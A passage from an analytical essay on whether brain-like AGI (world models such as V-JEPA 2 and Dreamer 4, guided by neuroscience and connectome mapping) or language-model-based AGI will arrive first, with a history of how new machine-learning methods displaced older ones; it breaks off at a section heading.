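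A person sets the task by supplying a picture of the goal. The system samples 800 possible movements, predicts the encoding after each one and measures its distance from the encoding of the goal picture. It then samples again around the best candidates, for ten rounds in all. The arm makes one movement of at most about 13 centimetres, and the system starts planning the next. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

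Assran and colleagues tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learned by imitating demonstrations:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure averages 20 trials, ten in each of two laboratories. With 16 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%, so the lead over Octo is convincing, but smaller differences could be due to chance. The team also tried planning with Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that generates video. Cosmos needed four minutes per movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's view that predicting encodings is more practical for planning than generating video, though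 Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

As with Dreamer 4, people supplied the longer plan. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave V-JEPA 2 two intermediate pictures and the final one, and the system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of movements. They also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. They say planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 100 million sequences of eight steps.

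Later versions plan further ahead. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate for grasping a cup from 60% to 70% with the same planning settings, and to 80% by planning eight steps ahead instead of one. These gains are only one and two extra successes in ten trials, and pick-and-place stayed at 80%. The model of Maes and colleagues has only 15 million weights, trains on one GPU in a few hours and plans in under a second, but they say it is also limited to short horizons. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, October 2026) reported larger gains. Success on long-horizon tasks rose from 10.9% with earlier JEPA models to 46.2%, and on tasks with a lot of physical contact from 28.6% to 89.7%.

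Progress is fast, and LeCun has money to continue. His company AMI raised a reported $1 billion in its first round, according to Dina. But these systems move blocks and cups, and nobody has shown a JEPA model planning a project whose actions are sending emails, hiring people and setting budgets.

The last step of the loop, correcting the model, also mostly stops once training ends. Dreamer 4 and the model of Maes and colleagues both keep their weights fixed while they act. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes an attempt by Wang, LeCun and two colleagues to change this. Their world model adapts during planning when, for example, an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

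### Search and simulators joined to language models

Language-model companies have added some of the same steps. Many systems now search at answer time by generating several attempts, scoring them and keeping the best. AlphaProof, for example, combines a language model with a search like AlphaZero's.

How much search helps depends on how well the system scores its attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being right. With ten independent attempts and a perfect checker, the system finds a right answer 97% of the time. If the scores are no better than chance, its success rate stays at 30%. Search therefore adds a great deal in mathematics and programming, but less in research judgment, which models are much worse at scoring.

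A coding agent often doesn't need to predict what a change will do, because it can run the program, see what happens and undo the change. In effect, it uses the real computer instead of a world model. An agent that runs a business has to predict how customers will react to a price rise, because it can't undo one that has driven them away.

The language model itself can make such predictions. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves had learned a usable model of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from its activations, and when they altered those activations, its predicted moves changed to match. In 2023 Shibo Hao and colleagues had a language model propose actions and predict the resulting situations in words, while a search program like MuZero's compared the options. A model with 33 billion weights planned better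 this way in a block-stacking test than GPT-4 did by reasoning step by step. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that language models can predict the results of actions, because an agent has to work out the rules of each unfamiliar game as it plays.

Language models do worse at predicting the physical world. In one test in the V-JEPA 2 paper, a system watches a video of someone cooking and predicts what the person will do one second later. An 8-billion-weight system built on a language model had the right action among its top five guesses 27.6% of the time, averaged over the types of action. A version of V-JEPA 2 with 300 million weights scored 32.7%, and the best version scored 39.7%. In October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être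 la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. If so, language models are an inefficient way to learn physics, which matters a lot for robots but much less for intellectual work.

Companies can also build the simulator separately. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a world that a person or an agent can move through. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* says that Genie 3 runs at 24 frames a second, stays consistent for minutes and could provide an "unlimited curriculum" of places to train agents. Google tested it with an agent called SIMA. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Genie did not receive the agent's goal and simulated only the results of its actions, as a world model should.

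The agent and the simulator now both contain language models. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind added Gemini, its main language model, to the agent. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced in October, in *Genie 4*, that Gemini models also steer the latest simulator. According to the product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, one Gemini model keeps the world's appearance and behaviour realistic, while others do the reasoning that keeps events coherent. An agent could then learn from its own experience in a world that depends on human data throughout. It is not yet known whether practice there would improve an agent's office work.

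Robot developers are combining the approaches too. Some take a network pretrained on text and images and train it to output movements, which produces a vision-language-action model. Others start from JEPA and add language. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's video encoder to a language model, and the combination achieved the best results yet for a model of its size on several video question-answering tests. They also want people to be able to give robots goals in words. *JEPA Dots* (2026) presents a JEPA world model for robots that take instructions in language.

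### Five criteria for "brain-like"

Because many systems mix the two routes, this section judges how brain-like a system is by five features that follow from the differences between the routes. A brain-like system would get most of its ability from its own experience, keep changing its weights in use, plan with an explicit world model, have a built-in source of reward, and depend little on human data. The table shows how three real systems and a hypothetical one compare on these features.

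| Criterion | Frontier agent, 2026 | Dreamer 4 | V-JEPA 2 with its planner | Language model with continual learning (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of ability | Predicting human text, then RLVR | Predicting recorded play, then practising in its own predictions | Predicting internet video | Human text at first, later perhaps its own experience |
| Weight updates in use | No | No | No | Yes |
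| Explicit world model with planning | Usually no separate model; plans in words | Has one, but uses it for practice before play | Yes, before every movement | Only if engineers add one |
| Built-in reward system | In training only | In training only, for 20 tasks people chose | None; a person supplies a goal picture | Depends on what drives the updates |
| Dependence on human data | Trillions of tokens | 2,541 hours of play | Over a million hours of video, plus 62 hours of robot operation | Trillions of tokens at first |

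None of the existing systems meets more than one or two of the criteria. LeCun's plans go further than V-JEPA 2. His 2022 blueprint for an intelligent machine includes a fixed module, the "intrinsic cost", that would do the job of pain and pleasure. Byrnes independently arrived at a similar picture of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

The older programs, MuZero and the third version of Dreamer, are more brain-like than their successors because they learned by acting, with a reward and no human examples. Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 are trained more like language models, with pretraining on a large body of recordings followed by adaptation on a much smaller amount of data about actions. Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer 4 needed key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video to learn most of what the actions do. This is some evidence for the language-model route,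 because even researchers who build world models have found it easier to start from human recordings. Silver and Sutton expect this advantage to be temporary.

The criterion about human data needs care because people would score badly on it. Most of what a mathematician knows, for example, came from teachers and books. If Byrnes is right that people come to understand such material while pretraining only copies it, then how a system uses human data matters more than how much it uses.

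### One route or two

Byrnes would classify a system by where its abilities come from, and much less by which features it has. Engineers can add a memory, a planner and a reward signal to a language model so that its list of features matches the brain's, but Byrnes would still expect it to stall on problems that its training text doesn't cover.

His criterion becomes more precise if we imagine replacing a finished system's pretrained network with an untrained one of the same design and leaving everything else in place. The third version of Dreamer would need only time to recover, because it started untrained. A 2026 coding agent would earn almost no rewards and would probably never recover. So a heavily modified language model would still belong to the language-model route as long as it could not regain its abilities from experience alone.

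The opposing view is that the routes will blend until the question of which came first has no good answer. One reader of Byrnes's post, who used to work in a laboratory that models the cortex, agrees with him that language models alone are nearing their limits, but still expects them to reach AGI first as parts of a larger system with memory and other components. The reader thinks later versions might come closer to model-based reinforcement learning.

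Continual learning would make the blend harder to classify, because the main source of a system's ability could change over time. Suppose a company pretrains a model on 40 trillion tokens and then runs a million copies, each of which learns from 10 million tokens of experience a day. Experience would exceed the pretraining data in volume after four days. Byrnes could fairly object that volume is a poor measure of what the model learned, as he says of RLVR. But nobody has a better measure that works for a large system in use, and the replacement test would be too expensive to run on such a system.

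The choice of criterion can therefore reverse the verdict. Imagine a forecaster who gives these odds for the first AGI:

- 30% that it is a language model with fixed weights
- 50% that it is a language model that keeps updating its weights
- 20% that it is a system that learned from its own experience, with an explicit world model and no pretraining on human text

Which route is more likely to reach AGI first depends on the criterion used to tell them apart, so two people could agree on all of the following odds and still predict different winners. Language models have an 80% chance of coming first if the criterion is the main source of ability, assuming the updating model still owes most of its ability to text. The brain-like route has a 70% chance if the criterion is whether the weights change in use. If the criterion is explicit planning, the brain-like route has a 20% chance, or 70% if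 engineers give the updating model a separate world model and planner.

An AGI's main source of ability is the best single criterion for judging which kind arrived first, because it distinguishes the two definitions used here. A text-pretrained AGI that learns on the job would therefore count as language-model-based, even though it would show that critics were right about much of what language models lack. An AGI built on JEPA might be neither kind. It would not be based on text, and it would count as brain-like only if it learned and planned more like the brain than V-JEPA 2 does.

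Other decisions call for other criteria. A regulator who wants to know how many organisations could build AGI should ask whether it needs expensive pretraining. Safety testers need to know whether the weights change after release. Someone worried about a system's goals should look at its reward function, even if the system began as a language model.

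## Whether neuroscience sets the pace

Nobody can build a brain-like AGI without knowing the algorithm it would run. If that knowledge has to come from experiments on brains, progress toward brain-like AGI will be limited by progress in neuroscience, and language models may have decades to reach AGI first. If machine-learning researchers can work out the algorithm without those experiments, a slow decade in neuroscience would do little to delay brain-like AGI.

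### A map, an explanation and a learning rule

Knowing how a brain works can mean several things. One is having a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a piece of brain and the connections between them. Another is knowing what a circuit computes, which might explain how cells in the eye signal that something is moving. A third is knowing the learning rules, which describe how experience changes the connections, and therefore how a baby's brain becomes an adult's.

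Engineers write the training program for every language model, so they know its learning rule, and they can read all its weights. But they can't explain most of what the trained network does. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team and now heads the non-profit Convergent Research, wants to describe the brain the way engineers describe such a network. In Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview from December 2025, he said this would mean finding the brain's architecture, learning rule, starting state and training signals, without having to find, for example, the circuit that recognises the Golden Gate Bridge.

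Byrnes makes a similar argument in his introduction to brain-like AGI. If the cortex learns from scratch, as he believes, most of the detail in an adult brain comes from learning, and programmers wouldn't need to write it by hand, just as they don't write a language model's weights. The size of the genome gives this some support. The genome has about 6 billion bits for 150 trillion synapses, or one bit for every 25,000 synapses, so it can't list the connections individually. But it could contain compact rules for growing elaborate circuits that need no learning, as spiders' ability to build webs without being taught suggests.

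Byrnes's older post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* uses the lobster's stomach as an example. About 30 neurons produce its rhythms, and although researchers have had the wiring diagram of those neurons for decades, they still can't fully explain how. (Byrnes took the example from a book and says he didn't check the studies behind it.) An engineer who wants a rhythm doesn't need that explanation and can write one line of Python. Byrnes thinks the same holds for the cortex, and that if a circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write ordinary code to do it.

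The argument is weaker for the cortex than for the lobster. "Produce a steady rhythm" is almost specific enough to program directly, but "learn a good model of the world from little data" is a problem that AI researchers have worked on for decades. Knowing that the cortex solves it doesn't show how. An engineer could probably ignore the chemistry of individual cells but might still need to know a lot about how the cortex changes its connections.

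Byrnes is less confident that anyone can find tidy explanations for the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he locates the brain's reward system, because evolution would keep an instinct that helped in 500 situations and did harm in 499 others. But he doubts that AGI needs most of these instincts. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he notes that some sociopaths have very unusual social instincts but still make elaborate plans and understand science perfectly well. He guesses that a minimal reward system would need curiosity, perhaps a drive to pay attention to human speech, and some signals that help set up the learning network. He thinks a competent researcher might get this right in a couple of tries, but allows that it could prove very hard.

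He expects debugging, scaling and training to add only a couple of years. Most of his estimate of 5 to 25 years is therefore time for somebody to discover how the cortex learns.

### How much of the brain researchers have mapped

To make a detailed connectome, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Neural activity has to be recorded separately, in a living animal. The table shows how far connectome mapping and activity recording had progressed by late 2025, and draws mostly on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025).

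| Animal | Map at the level of synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, 302 neurons | About ten complete maps | About half |
| Fruit fly, on the order of 100,000 neurons | Complete adult brain | Tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse, about 70 million neurons | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
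| Human | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Small patches, in hospital patients |

The 2024 paper *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* maps a fly's brain and puts the number of synapses at around 100 million. That is enough for a fly to walk, navigate, interact with other flies and form long-term memories.

The MICrONS project produced the mouse map, which is more useful for studying computation because it combines wiring with activity. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes how researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while an awake mouse watched videos, then mapped the same tissue. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 120,000 of the cells as neurons and say that data pairing structure with activity in one animal are exceptionally rare.

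The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, the low end of a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives that estimate as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Newer software makes far fewer tracing errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it has brought the cost of proofreading down to about the cost of imaging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the total cost heading towards $1 per neuron by 2030, or $70 million for a mouse brain.

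E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation that Convergent Research helped to set up, hopes to do better by labelling neurons with different combinations of proteins, so that software can tell when two separate fragments belong to the same cell and correct the map. Marblestone told Patel that E11 Bio and others are aiming to map a whole mouse brain for the low tens of millions of dollars. If that means $10–30 million, it works out at 14 to 43 cents per neuron. A human brain is about 1,000 times bigger and would still cost $10–30 billion to map at that price.

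### What a map leaves out

Researchers published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986. Forty years later, computer models that include the worm's body and surroundings reproduce some of its behaviours, but nobody has a faithful model of the whole animal. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how the many chemicals that alter neurons' responses affect them. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function from structure remains unsolved, and that several models often fit even recordings of activity equally well.

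Despite the failure to understand the worm, Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than a 100-neuron nervous system. Any detail of the small system might be a special adaptation to something that happens once in five generations, whereas human intelligence is a known set of abilities, so researchers can tell when they have reproduced it. This argument is convenient for him because it lets him discount the field's longest-running failure, but it is reasonable on one point. A worm does only simple kinds of learning, so it is a poor place to look for a general learning rule. Research on the worm is strong evidence that a map of a nervous system doesn't explain how it works, but much weaker evidence about how long it will take to find the cortex's learning rule.

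In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that powered early home computers and game consoles. They worked with a simulated chip and its complete wiring map, and treated three video games as its behaviours. Then they removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* from running but not the other two games. These transistors carry out basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program might use, but someone who didn't know about computers might conclude that they were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

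Jonas and Kording also compared the transistors' switching with the brightness of the screen and looked for rhythms in the chip's overall activity. They found plenty of patterns, but none from which they could have worked out how the chip fetches and carries out an instruction. Their data were far better than any neuroscientist's, because they could record every transistor without error for as long as they liked. More data of the same kind therefore won't necessarily help.

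"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" deliberately analysed a chip as if nothing were known about computing. An engineer who expected to find adders and registers could have looked for them in the wiring. The chip also doesn't learn, so the experiment couldn't test whether neuroscientists can discover a learning rule.

Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that theories of the cortex conflict and that their simulations are toys. This weakens his case more than the worm or the chip does, because the cortex is the part he wants to copy. Neuroscientists may lack the data to choose between the theories. Or all the theories may be wrong, in which case better data could rule them out without suggesting a replacement. A programmer with the right idea could test it without brain data, by running it as a program and seeing what it learns.

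### Which field led the other

AI began with an idea from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as either on or off, and argued that networks of such neurons could do logic. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio calls their model, in effect, the first artificial neural network. Later ideas in AI are harder to credit to biology.

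Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, are the usual example of a successful transfer from neuroscience to AI. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in 1959 that certain cells in a cat's visual cortex each respond to light in one small region of what the eye sees. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this principle in 1980, and LeCun and his colleagues trained a practical version with modern methods in 1989. In these networks, every unit in a layer applies the same small filter at a different position. If the filter has 25 weights and there are 1,000 positions, the network learns 25 weights instead of 25,000. That saving made the networks practical. Engineers took the general layout from biology, but much of the benefit came from reusing one filter, which the brain doesn't do. The regions that Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded to differed in shape and layout,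 and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across.

Replay has a similar reputation. The hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, reactivates patterns from recent experience during rest and sleep. DeepMind's 2013 Atari program stored its past moves and trained on them again, a technique Marblestone describes in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* as partly an echo of the hippocampus. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but the engineer Long-Ji Lin had introduced it to reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before the best-known evidence of replay in sleeping rats.

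With temporal-difference learning, the engineers were clearly ahead. The method, which Sutton set out in 1988, improves a system's predictions of future reward by using the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) the reward the system had expected from its previous situation, V(s′) what it expects from the new one, and γ a discount for delay. Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a monkey gets juice worth 1, and ignore the discount. At first the juice is a surprise, so δ is 1 when it arrives. Once the monkey has learned the connection, δ is 1 when the light comes on and 0 when the juice arrives on schedule. If the juice fails to arrive, δ is −1.

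Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave like this. They fire strongly at unexpected juice, later at the light, and go quiet when expected juice doesn't come. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported the match in 1997, nine years after Sutton's paper. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* accordingly describes the link to dopamine as a convergence between the fields rather than as the source of the method.

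Sutton and Andrew Barto had been modelling how animals learn associations since before 1981, and this did influence the problem they chose. But they had much the same animal data in 1981 as in 1990, and only their later model used temporal differences. Between those dates, they had worked out mathematically what a system that learns from delayed reward has to do.

Transformers draw even less on the brain. Even Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who argues that AI should learn more from biology, calls them "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI" in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024). Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

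So biology suggested some problems and a general kind of machine, while engineers supplied nearly all the working algorithms. But neuroscientists recognised temporal-difference learning in dopamine because Sutton had already written down the formula. If the cortex uses an algorithm that no engineer has invented, neuroscientists could have been recording its effects for years without recognising it, and this record would not include it.

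### Marblestone's case for studying rewards

Marblestone thinks neuroscience can still contribute a lot to AI, because AI researchers have neglected training objectives. He argues that they have done well on architectures and learning rules but train their networks on mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution built many specialised training signals, which switch on at different ages and teach different areas of the brain. These signals would form a curriculum and could help explain how people learn so much from so little data.

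He relies heavily on Byrnes's theory of how simple instincts can become attached to learned ideas. Suppose a baby flinches whenever something small and dark moves quickly towards it. This reflex comes from the brainstem, which has no concept of a spider. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch, and it can use anything in the world model as evidence. Eventually the sentence "there's a spider on your back" is enough to trigger the prediction and the fear. In the same way, evolution could make people care about the opinion of an admired colleague without any built-in way to represent colleagues.

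Some evidence fits the general idea. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, regions where one would expect elaborate built-in machinery. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, and this response stops when the bird sings to a mate. Asterisk presents these findings as support, though Marblestone acknowledges there that the details are far from validated.

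The findings show that brains contain complicated reward systems, but Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone is using, thinks a simple one would be enough for AGI. Marblestone largely accepts this. He told Patel that language models learned language without any social drives, and that the main reason to study human rewards may be to make AI safe. If so, his research matters much more for the goals of a brain-like AGI than for when it arrives.

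Marblestone makes a stronger argument about timing when he discusses brain maps. Patel objected that researchers can see every weight in a language model and still don't know why it is intelligent, so a map of the brain's connections, or connectome, might teach them just as little. Marblestone answered that he would use the map to choose between existing hypotheses. For example, nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex connects to the hearing areas in the same way as to the visual areas, or how many broad types of reward signal there are. Answering such questions with separate experiments would take a very long time, whereas a connectome could answer many at once. This approach avoids the main mistake in the microprocessor experiment, because researchers would start with ideas about what to look for. It would work only if one of those ideas is right. Marblestone mentions the neuroscientist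 György Buzsáki, who thinks that none of them is and that the field needs a new vocabulary drawn from the brain itself.

Marblestone wants to map a whole mouse brain, the reward-related regions of a human brain, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He estimates this would take about ten years of concentrated effort and cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. His organisation would benefit from that money, but he says the plan would hardly matter if AGI arrives around 2027. His own guess is that AGI is closer to ten years away.

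### Bottleneck, source of hints, or unnecessary

If neuroscience is the bottleneck, brain-like AGI will probably arrive after language-model-based AGI. The best evidence that it is the bottleneck is the disagreement among theories of the cortex. Even if funders had committed the money at the start of 2026, Marblestone's maps would be ready around 2036. Someone would then have to extract the learning rule from them, and the couple of years of engineering that Byrnes expects would come after that. AI could speed up the research, but that AI would probably be a language model already closer to AGI than today's.

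Neuroscience might instead provide hints that a machine-learning researcher could use without waiting for a complete map. This view best fits the history of convolutional networks. The hints may even be in print already, which could be called a neuroscience overhang. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* makes the related claim that a handful of scientific papers could describe the brain's core learning algorithm, and that computers would be running it at scale within ten years of publication. The post deliberately leaves out some of its technical reasons, so readers can't check them.

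Marblestone gives a better reason to take an overhang seriously. Academic scientists get little credit for combining other people's findings into a speculative theory, because doing so doesn't produce an obvious next experiment or a project for a student. Byrnes, a former physicist who works outside the laboratories, built his theory from published papers, and others could do the same for the cortex. But an overhang exists only if the important facts are already known, and Marblestone's list of unanswered questions suggests that many are not. If there is an overhang, brain-like AGI could come at almost any time, and progress in mapping would give no warning of it.

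Temporal-difference learning suggests that building brain-like AGI may not require neuroscience. Sutton found the algorithm by thinking about how to predict reward, and brains seem to use it too. He is now trying to do the same on a larger scale with OaK. An AGI built on an algorithm found this way would still count as brain-like. But one success with reward prediction doesn't show that engineers will also find whatever the cortex does, and they have been looking for a long time.

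AI engineers have never had to wait for a detailed account of a brain circuit before making progress, which suggests that neuroscience provides useful hints rather than acting as a strict bottleneck. That makes the brain-like route somewhat more likely to come first than the slow pace of brain mapping suggests. But the companies that build language models can read the same neuroscience papers. Marblestone describes one way they might use brain data directly, by training an ordinary network to predict recordings of people's brain activity alongside its usual task. If hints like this improve language models too, a discovery about the brain could help language-model-based AGI arrive first.

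## How new methods have displaced old ones, and what protects the current one

The inventors of a better learning algorithm would still need chips, money and colleagues to make it the standard one, and most of these now go to language models. Yet machine learning researchers have changed their main method several times since 2012, each time within about three years of the new method clearly outperforming the old one at some task.

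### Four takeovers since 2012

ImageNet, an annual contest that ran from 2010 to 2017, asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. At first, most entrants chose by hand which patterns of shape and colour their programs would look for. The best such program mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, according to Olga Russakovsky and colleagues' *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a deep convolutional network that learned which patterns to look for, and it mislabelled 16.4%. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody had entered a deep network in the first two years. By 2013 the vast majority of entries used one.

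Many of the losing teams switched to deep networks. Oxford's group had an error rate of 27.0% with the old approach in 2012, 15.2% with deep networks in 2013, and 7.3% in 2014. Amsterdam's error rate fell from 29.6% to 14.3% in one year. But Xerox's European laboratory, which had the best result in 2011, is not among the entrants listed for 2013 or 2014.

According to *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of a study of sudden technological progress by the research group AI Impacts, AlexNet made as much progress as three to six years at the earlier rate. The lower figure assumes that the error rate falls by the same amount each year. The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, so the same drop the next year would have brought it to 23.4%. AlexNet's error rate was 7 percentage points below that, which put it about three years ahead. The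 higher figure uses the reciprocal of the error rate, because errors get harder to remove as fewer remain. Both figures rely on a trend drawn from only two data points.

Machine translation changed more gradually. In the early 2010s the leading systems were phrase-based, meaning they assembled a translation from a stored table of matching phrases. Sennrich, in *NMT*, dates the first purely neural system to 2013, the first competitive one to 2015 and neural dominance to 2016. One of the first wins was by only 0.5 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, report the best or joint best result in seven of eight translation directions, among systems limited to the supplied training data. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (2016) found neural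 systems equal to or better than phrase-based ones in 29 of 30 translation directions. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, cut errors by an average of 60% compared with the phrase-based system Google was then using.

Phrase-based translation systems used neural networks as components before purely neural systems replaced them. *Neural Network Models* credits Holger Schwenk and colleagues with introducing neural language models to translation in 2006, to re-rank a statistical system's candidate translations. Wu and colleagues say that later hybrids improved results considerably but kept the shortcomings of the phrase-based core. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) calls the switch to purely neural systems a "radical and sudden departure" from much earlier research. This precedent is evidence against the view that language models will survive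 by absorbing new ideas. But the hybrids kept the old method ahead for most of a decade, and a similar delay could be long enough for language models to reach AGI first.

The transformer kept most of what came before it. Translation engineers already combined recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with attention, a mechanism for looking back at the relevant words. The transformer's designers at Google dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025) calls this change "a gradual evolution". In 2017 they beat the best earlier English-to-German result by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. About a year later, *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018) listed 29 transformer systems, four older neural systems, three phrase-based systems and two rule-based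 systems in the field's annual contest. Koehn, who had led work on the phrase-based toolkit Moses, was by then entering neural systems too.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given performance about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. But the gain depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that recurrent networks needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer is a real example of the scale-dependent innovations that Davidson describes.

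Reasoning models spread fastest of all. A 2022 method called STaR trained language models on whichever of their own solutions reached the right answer. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, which it had trained to reason using reinforcement learning, solved 74% of the problems on an American mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic had all released reasoning models by the end of February 2025, although OpenAI had not published its method.

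| Change | Early version | First clear win | Dominant | Size of the win | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks in image recognition | 1989 | 2012 | 2013 | 16.4% errors against 26.2% | Data and many teams, but not hand-designed features |
| Neural translation | 2013 | 2015–2016 | 2016 | 0.5 BLEU at first, then 60% fewer errors at Google | Data, tests and many staff, but not phrase tables |
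| Transformers | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 in translation, about 2020 in language models | More than 2 BLEU | Nearly everything except recurrence |
| Reasoning models | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 74% against 12% on a mathematics competition | Everything, including the pretrained network |

New methods have taken from about one year to 24 to go from an early version to dominance, though these figures depend on which version counts as the first. Sennrich also lists a neural translation experiment from 1987 with a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words, which would make the wait 29 years instead of three. The time from a clear win to dominance varies much less. A rival to language models could therefore look like a failure for decades and still take over quickly after a clear win.

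None of these advances was close to the jump Byrnes expects. AlexNet's gain equaled three to six years of earlier progress, and the transformer's equaled nearly two. By a rough comparison of capability scores, o1's gain also equaled about two years. Three of the four new methods used more computation than the ones they replaced. Only the transformer used less for the same work, and its sevenfold reduction is far smaller than the thousandfold reduction Byrnes predicts.

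### Methods that did not take over

Hinton, who helped create AlexNet, proposed capsule networks with two colleagues in 2017 to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites Paul Barham and Michael Isard's finding that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Capsule networks never became competitive on large image collections, though their slowness on these chips may not have been the only reason.

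State-space models compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size, so doubling the length of a text doubles the work instead of quadrupling it, as attention does. Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, matched transformers twice its size in tests of versions with up to about 3 billion weights. But a fixed memory loses exact details that attention can look up, so developers have often combined state-space and attention layers. These hybrids are still language models, because developers pretrain them to predict text.

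Spiking networks are the most obviously brain-like of the three. Their units send brief all-or-nothing pulses, as neurons do. A small change to a weight usually leaves the pulses unchanged, so the standard training method, which adjusts weights according to how small changes affect the error, doesn't work directly. Researchers have found ways around this, and IBM and Intel have built special chips for these networks, but no spiking network has rivalled the leading language models or provided the learning algorithm that Byrnes is looking for.

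More data did not keep an older method competitive either. Koehn notes that in 2014 translation researchers used a language model that counted short sequences of words in 975 billion tokens of web text, about 120 times the 8 billion he gives for GPT-2. Of the two, only GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, so the algorithm mattered more than the amount of text.

Any list of failures is provisional. In 2011 convolutional networks would have been on it.

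### How often technologies jump

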